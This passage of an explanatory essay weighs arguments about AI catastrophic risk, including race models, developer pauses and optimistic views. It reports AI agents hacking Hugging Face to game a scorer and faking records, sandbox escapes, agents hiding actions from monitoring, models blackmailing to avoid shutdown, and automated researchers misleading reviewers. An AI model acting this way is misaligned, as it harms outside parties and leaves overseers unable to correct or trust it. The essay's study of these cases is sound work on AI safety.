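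Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. The faked entries the investigators found were all small, obvious trials. In the reasoning they examined, the agents always aimed to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

Much of this fits the theory. The score was a proxy for the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure, and the agents pursued the score. They sought access to other computers and information about the scorer as instrumental goals. Nobody had asked for this, and the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical.

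A simple theory of self-preservation would not predict some of the agents' other behavior. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some cases, which might explain this.

The incident is also weaker evidence about the default outcome than it seems. The test was about hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards to measure the model's abilities. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't say whether ordinary training would usually produce it or whether something unusual about the research model caused it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents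 too charitably.

But it wasn't an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from this without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out in total.

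### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

These experiments and incidents show that AI systems can learn to cheat, deceive and break into computers without anyone intending it. But no one has proved that a system would go on to take lasting control away from people. To do that, it would need to keep pursuing an aim that conflicts with human control after its task was over, and be capable enough to succeed when people tried to stop it.

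There is little evidence of either so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score on a test, and the investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged that limited ability is still a more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control than good alignment, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve.

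Someone who expects harm by default could reply that a system can do harm without any grand ambition. If agents will attack an outside company to learn how a scorer works, then much more capable agents might interfere with the people who run the scorer, since those people can change the score or end the test. A reader who commented on an essay at Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the Hugging Face investigators, thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and found it useful to hide information and influence the evaluator. This explanation is less sinister than scheming but not much more comforting, because it would apply to any system that tries hard enough.

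The investigator's personal view is that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". A warning shot is useful only if people respond to it. If developers learn from failures like this one while AI systems are still too weak to do irreversible damage, then evidence that carelessness is dangerous also makes it less likely to continue.

Researchers can agree about the misbehaviour and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose two researchers think that, without special care, there is a 90% chance that advanced systems will cheat and break rules as these agents did. One puts the chance that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment at 10%, and the other puts it at 60%. If there were no other route to disaster, they would put the chance of disaster without special care at 9% and 54%. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 give good reason to accept a figure of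 about 90% for misbehaviour, but little evidence on whether the chance that it would lead to disaster is closer to 10% or 60%.

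## The view that competition rewards taking less care

A developer that knows how to stop its systems from misbehaving may still not do so, because the work takes time and a rival could use that time to get ahead. This argument is only about the chance that developers will be careless, or P(no care), so someone can accept it and still think AI is fairly easy to make safe.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work to their own disadvantage to some extent, but most of their pauses followed an incident and lasted only weeks, and new frontier models kept coming out.

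Part of the argument is familiar from pollution. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But if the company would bear only 1% of the harm, its own expected saving is just $100 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for the precaution.

Extinction is different because it would also kill the company's owners and staff, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. An early model of an AI race shows why that reason might not make them careful enough.

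### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of precautions, s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

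Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the hostility between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team's capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

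Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium for n teams is:

s = μ / (e × n) if μ is less than e × n, and otherwise s = 1

For two fully hostile teams (n = 2, e = 1) with μ = 1, this gives s = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50%, even though both teams could have chosen complete safety.

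The teams stop at 0.5 because neither would gain by cutting safety further. Suppose one team lowers its safety level from 0.5 to 0.49. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, and since a win is worth 0.5, it gains about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less likely to succeed, so it also loses 0.005. If both teams were at 0.8, a team making the same cut would gain 0.008 and still lose 0.005, so they would keep cutting.

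Both teams would be better off if they agreed to be completely safe. According to the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each would then expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if one of them secretly cut its safety level to 0.8, it would win 68% of the time and raise its own payoff to 0.54, so the agreement would need a way to catch cheating.

### Rivals, hostility and information

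Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

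Extra teams raise the risk here because each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. Hostility between teams also raises the risk, because a team that hates the thought of a rival winning will take more chances to prevent it.

Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, so two fully hostile teams (e = 1) have an average safety level of a third and a 67% chance of disaster.

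The risk falls as μ, the importance of capability, rises. If μ were 2, two hostile teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability would choose complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, extra rivals can reduce the risk if μ is high enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

### What the results depend on

None of these percentages is a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so we can't use their model to judge whether the default outcome is dangerous. The model also leaves out customers and the law, and it assumes that safety measures always slow development.

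If the first assumption is changed to make AI less dangerous, teams can end up taking less care. Suppose an AI built with no precautions had only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and precautions reduced that chance in proportion. With two hostile teams and μ = 1, a team that dropped every precaution would be certain to beat a completely safe rival, and would then succeed 90% of the time. Its rival would have the same incentive, so neither would take any precautions, and the overall risk would be 10%.

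The assumption of a single round also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of that research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits. The companies ignore everyone else's losses. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they hold back without any government telling them to. At intermediate risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

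For example, suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety research limits growth to 5%. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, the companies earn more by holding back only when that risk is above 5%. At 4%, they would race, even though the chance of disaster within ten years would be about a third.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race with the same pattern. If two teams can only be always safe or always unsafe, the race's payoffs lead both to be unsafe when the maximum risk is below 51.5% and both to be safe when it is above 92.1%. Between those figures, each team does best by matching the other.

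Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. Real companies can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether companies should be open about their progress.

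### Signs of a race in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version of its safety policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model with public information, where the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. In that model only the winner's precautions count, so a careful team that loses protects nobody. This is a serious argument for the change, but every company in the race can make it.

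In the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Prospectuses tend to list every risk the company's lawyers can think of, but a false statement in one can have legal consequences, so the warning is better evidence than a speech would be.

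Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for help with the problem in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse. AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that developers must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

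He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which doesn't require it to slow down. Amodei argued for coordination partly on the grounds that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". We would expect this argument from someone who thinks more care is needed but that a developer taking it alone would fall too far behind its competitors.

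A company in the lead also has an interest in limiting how fast AI is developed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal even though two of those companies were behind.

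Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In the race model's terms, hostility looks higher between the two countries than between the American companies.

### The pauses and whether they held

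Companies sometimes stop work despite competition, and OpenAI has done so twice. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios, the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

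In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted at most eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI tightened security, blocked internet access, and set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed.

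Outsiders could check only part of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

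OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised on 28 September. This is better evidence than either training pause that companies can still take care when they face competition, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model, and gave up a product launch to do so.

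Anthropic's record is similar. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

In November Anthropic went further, delaying pretraining of its next model from November to January and pausing general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic says the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That makes the delay look worthwhile, but it also suggests the company had left a lot of security work undone at its normal speed.

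Tech Trenches objects that nobody can confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, gives the claim some support because it already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The same article notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The product it postponed was for next year.

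Google doesn't appear to have slowed down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost and weak evidence for the details. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept going, the delay would use up about half its lead.

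### Does care come only after incidents?

On this record, developers have mostly slowed down after something had already gone wrong. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed escapes, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Even the November delay came four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei thought every developer should treat as its own.

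The clearest exception is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June, before that attack. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic voluntarily gave up much of its lead only months after weakening its formal promise to pause. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because the company acted on test results, but only after two escapes and a great deal of bad publicity.

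Fudenberg and Koh's model fits this pattern better than the original race model does. In it, companies race while they think the risk is low, hold back when it looks high, and revise their estimate after an incident. As with any warning, this helps only if the early failures do limited damage.

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition still matters. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require of every developer. Some of the gap may reflect caution about an untried rule rather than competition, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says they may increase.

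The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI improving itself will take six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total, while waits of the length Amodei recommends would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

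### Customers, courts and regulators

A possible reply is that unsafe products lose money, because customers don't want agents that break into other companies, and victims can sue. Amodei (2026) thinks companies also compete for staff by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

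Customers can discipline an unsafe developer only if they find out that it is unsafe. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which an unsafe team may be exposed and lose its sales. Suppose two teams share a $300 million market, precautions cost each team $50 million, and an unsafe team works twice as fast. If both are safe, each makes $100 million. If only one skips the precautions, it takes two-thirds of the market, or $200 million, so it can expect to make more than a safe team would if the chance of exposure is below 50%. A prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

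Customers notice when an agent deletes their files but are unlikely to notice a hidden flaw, so the market probably rewards everyday reliability much more than protection against a rare catastrophe.

Liability has a similar limit. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so a court could make it bear at most a tenth of the cost, and after human extinction no one could sue. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation, because he doesn't think either is enough alone.

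Regulation could in principle solve the problem of the race by applying the same rule to everyone, but critics worry about who would write the rule. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also suspects that such rules would protect established companies, and adds that Amodei said nothing about keeping the regulators in line.

### What the White House accord requires

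On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into systems;
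- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and make sure someone fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four promises limits how fast a company can develop AI or requires it to stop if a model fails a test.

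Outside audits could still weaken the incentive to take less care by making lapses more likely to be exposed. But under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival would learn little about whether it could safely slow down too. Thezvi says that even Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised evaluators the same access as employees, have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

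OpenAI signed the accord but evidently didn't think it had settled the matter. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company wrote on 30 November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

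## The view that ordinary development will be safe enough

Some researchers think companies will make AI safe in the course of making it useful, because customers won't pay for systems that don't follow instructions. Others expect AI to spread too slowly to catch people unprepared, or think predictions of catastrophe are unscientific. Their case is strong for present systems but weaker for future systems whose work people can't check. Most of it also depends on safety work that somebody has to do deliberately.

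### Safety as a by-product of usefulness

An assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product, so a company has to train its models to do what people ask before it can sell them. If that training also made the models safe, the company would need to spend little extra on safety, and the cheapest capable design would usually be a safe one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who reject the counting argument, gave technical reasons for this kind of optimism in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their main arguments and disputes several.

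Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain or adjust it directly, so they rely on example, praise and punishment, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, choose everything it sees, and rerun a test from the same starting point. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI should be much easier to control than people are.

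They also think that training would remove a secret plan to kill people. Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to their internal numbers to improve the score. Circuitry that held such a plan wouldn't improve the score, so training would gradually repurpose it for something that did.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic pointed out in a comment on Byrnes's essay that this works only while deceiving people doesn't improve the score. Human graders reward answers that look good to them, so a system that can slip errors past them may score higher by deceiving them. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 points, while a misleading one scores 8 if it fools the grader and 0 if it doesn't. The misleading answer then has the higher average score if the grader's chance of noticing is below one in eight. A grader who understands the work will probably do better than that,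 but one checking a system much smarter than she is may not, and gradient descent would then strengthen the deception.

Marks agreed with Belrose and Pope on several points, and was very optimistic about staying safe with systems not much smarter than the smartest humans. Belrose and Pope go further and expect each controllable generation of AI to help control the next, "even to very high levels of capability". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that this works if each generation shares its makers' aims, but not if people are merely containing it. A contained system could do useful work for years and then turn on people during the first task too hard for them to check. He thought a risk below 1% was too optimistic without a better account of how people would handle superhuman models.

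Byrnes worries instead that people might not use an easy solution even if they had one. He argues that someone will build an AI that badly wants to achieve something, whether they do it to make money, to win a war or just to see what happens. He thinks this alone would make a takeover likely. His argument is about P(no care) and doesn't rebut the technical case for easy control.

Critics also object that developers can have all of a network's numbers and still be far from understanding them. Byrnes thinks it might take decades to explain properly why a language model answered "apple" and not "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane could quickly explain why it pitches to the left. But Belrose and Pope's argument requires only that developers can adjust a network, which they can do without being able to explain it.

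### The record of recent models

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He had set out his reasons in *Alignment will happen by default*. Companies have trained their models with more and more reinforcement learning. On the classic theory, rewarding models for a proxy of what people want should have taught them goals that people don't share. In his experience, they have mostly become better at following their developers' intentions. He thinks the models learned what people consider good and bad from the writing they first trained on, so later training only has to draw it out.

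He cites an experiment in which an AI system managing investments made an illegal trade after colleagues hinted that the firm needed the money. It almost never did so when the instructions strongly discouraged insider trading. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a model against a detector that looked for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, and the rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

Some of his readers had seen much worse behaviour. One said that models regularly gave him invented quotations that looked like what he had asked for. Another cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to say if a task was impossible. That directly contradicts the idea that models behave once they know what people want. So does the Hugging Face attack, which happened after he wrote, because the agents' reasoning shows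 they knew it was out of bounds.

In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a more cautious version of the optimistic case in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Leading models were lying and cheating, and most would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Later that year, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike says behaviour like the blackmail fell to "essentially 0" after his team added some examples, prompts and other training data aimed at it.

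This is good evidence that fixes can be simple, though it comes from the company selling the models, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect. But in this case ordinary training made the models misbehave and deliberate work removed the problem, as expected under the conditional reading. Leike also warns that because models are easy to steer, it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

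The largest change of mind that Transformer reports is that of David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Few published estimates include such a condition. It still allows for some care, because developers could keep using the methods they already have.

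Risk can rise even as AI systems behave better, because the damage they can do also grows. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If misbehaviour became half as common each year while each instance did three times as much damage, expected harm would still rise by 50% a year.

Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague, accepts that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he thinks developers have not yet faced the hard part of the problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he revisits three dangers he described in early 2024. At that time he gave a 5–10% chance that large-scale text prediction would by itself create a catastrophically misaligned model, and he has since lowered that to 1–5%. He also gave a 10–15% chance that reinforcement learning would bring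 out a harmful personality the model had picked up from its training text. Developers have seen mild versions of this, but so far the bad personalities have been easy to spot.

His largest figure, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. This training rewards a system for gathering money and influence. A system that formed its own long-term goals might then behave well in training so that nobody changed them. Hubinger says developers have done too little of this training for the danger to show, so the good record of today's models can't rule it out. One critic, in a reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks that record is some evidence against the danger, because today's models show that intelligence doesn't always look like "ruthless optimization". Leike, whose view is closer to Hubinger's, says researchers are still working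 "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce.

### Slow adoption and limited power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its major effects to take decades, and they don't rely on AI being well aligned.

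They argue that a better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

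Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system can escape human control only if it gains power. People who expect harm by default tend to assume it will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting its power, and recommend audits, constant monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires.

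Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to encourage much of the work of keeping AI under control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. In the self-driving car industry, the cautious Waymo took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they accept that customers often can't judge safety, and that mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies all cut corners until regulation penalised them for it. They want AI to be regulated industry by industry.

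The attack on Hugging Face exposes a weakness in this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. But the attack happened during a test, without any hospital or bank having to adopt AI first, and most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. AI companies have also adopted AI much faster than other businesses. Leike says that Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude was writing almost all of it by the end of the year.

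The attack weakens their case for control less, because OpenAI's later security fixes are the kind of remedy they recommend. One of the main disputes is whether such measures would work on much more capable systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that control is enough without alignment, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that the concept of superintelligence is nearly meaningless.

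Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can control AI depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people assisted by AI. To make this testable, they predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion will be hard to settle. They give little weight to an AI persuading people to donate to charity, for example, because people often do that willingly.

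They also give no probabilities, and say they are describing what they see as the median outcome. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would also describe a median outcome without one. So their forecast is compatible with the typical answer in the 2024 survey, even if they would probably give a lower number.

### LeCun's bet on different designs

Yann LeCun, whose estimate of the risk is below 0.01%, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level AI. If he is right, the misbehaviour of today's models is weak evidence about the systems that people fear. He expects later designs to have safety built in. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a machine that would plan by predicting the results of its actions and judging those results partly by built-in objectives that it couldn't unlearn.

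Byrnes also expects powerful AI to differ greatly from language models, but this makes him more worried. He has in mind a system that would keep learning as it worked, as a brain does. A safety test from last week might not apply to it today, because it would have changed since. It might also hide a desire for years without acting on it, as a person can. Belrose answers that developers could include this kind of learning in their tests, and could still stop such a system or return it to an earlier state.

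LeCun's position fits badly with the other optimistic arguments. Garriga-Alonso's best evidence is that language models have turned out to be well behaved. If a different kind of system replaces them, as LeCun expects, neither their good behaviour nor their misbehaviour is evidence about how the new system will behave.

Developers would also have to know which objectives to build in. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn drives behind human compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. A fixed objective that left something out would have the same problem as any other proxy. Researchers may solve this, but LeCun's forecast assumes that they will, and that companies will then choose the safe design over whatever else works. A system could also do great damage without reaching human-level intelligence, so LeCun could be right about language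 models and still be too confident about the risk.

### Untestable claims and physical obstacles

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, objects that claims about AI causing extinction can't be falsified. A scientific claim should rule something out, and it is hard to say what observation of present systems would count against these claims. If models misbehave, that is a warning sign, and if they stop, they may be hiding it, as METR warned. Since both results fit the claims, neither is strong evidence for them.

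The objection is a reason to distrust precise numbers, but not a reason to think the risk is small. The claim that AI will never cause extinction is just as hard to test in advance, since only extinction could refute it. Some steps in the argument can be tested, however. Hubinger wants researchers to create deliberately misaligned models (*model organisms*) and use them to find out whether training on long tasks produces systems that seek power. People still disagree about who has to prove their case. Engineers expect the builder of a nuclear plant to show that it is safe before switching it on, and many worried researchers would like the same rule for superintelligence.

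The computer scientist Eric Xing points to the physical obstacles to a catastrophe. Software can't build a factory or release a virus without machines or people to act for it, and at each step something can break or someone can notice. This objection is strongest against stories in which AI kills everyone within days. An AI system could still pay people to act for it, or trick them into it, as human criminals do. The surveys' worst outcome also includes a permanent loss of human power, which could happen gradually and without any physical attack as people handed over more decisions to AI. Physical obstacles probably lower the risk and give people more time to respond, but nobody has measured by how much.

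### Automated fixes and developers' own ratings

If AI systems could do the safety research themselves, making AI safe might take so little effort that competition no longer discouraged it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested a limited form of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study comes largely from Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was in the fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in other models, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking.

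Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

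A model that went from 60% to 80% on a safety test would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five tests, so they couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. If a method closed half of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 33%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

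The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers about seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150.

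Most of the models the agents worked on were far smaller than commercial models. A more realistic trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The early version had received some of that training before the trial, so its score was not entirely due to Sonnet 5's corrections.

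The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. The team confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a method that broke the rules. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts.

The study's biggest limitation is that it dealt with "well-characterized" failures, as its title says, meaning ones that researchers already knew about and had tests for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes what could go wrong with failures that are harder to measure. In its scenario, the automated research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the developer wrongly concludes that the next model is safe. This could happen even if no AI system was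 trying to sabotage the work.

Anthropic also gave a reassuring rating of its own product. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report for a model it released in September 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment "low". But a developer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and "low" isn't a probability that can be compared with a survey answer. The rating also describes one model after Anthropic's safety training, so it is evidence about the risk when developers take care. The same is true of the automated study, whose agents were doing safety work throughout.

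### What "ordinary" includes

Few of these optimists argue against taking care. Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment will happen by default, but adds that "we should still do all the obvious things for alignment". One reader who gave alignment by default a chance of about 40% said that by "default" they meant hundreds of very smart people working on it day and night. Narayanan and Kapoor count on regulation to fill the gaps the market leaves.

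Someone who expects harm by default could agree with all of this, because by "default" she means what happens without safety work. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 2% with today's level of safety work and 40% with none. They differ only in what they count as ordinary development. One includes the safety work and says that ordinary development is safe enough, while the other considers it a special effort and says that AI will go badly unless people direct it carefully.

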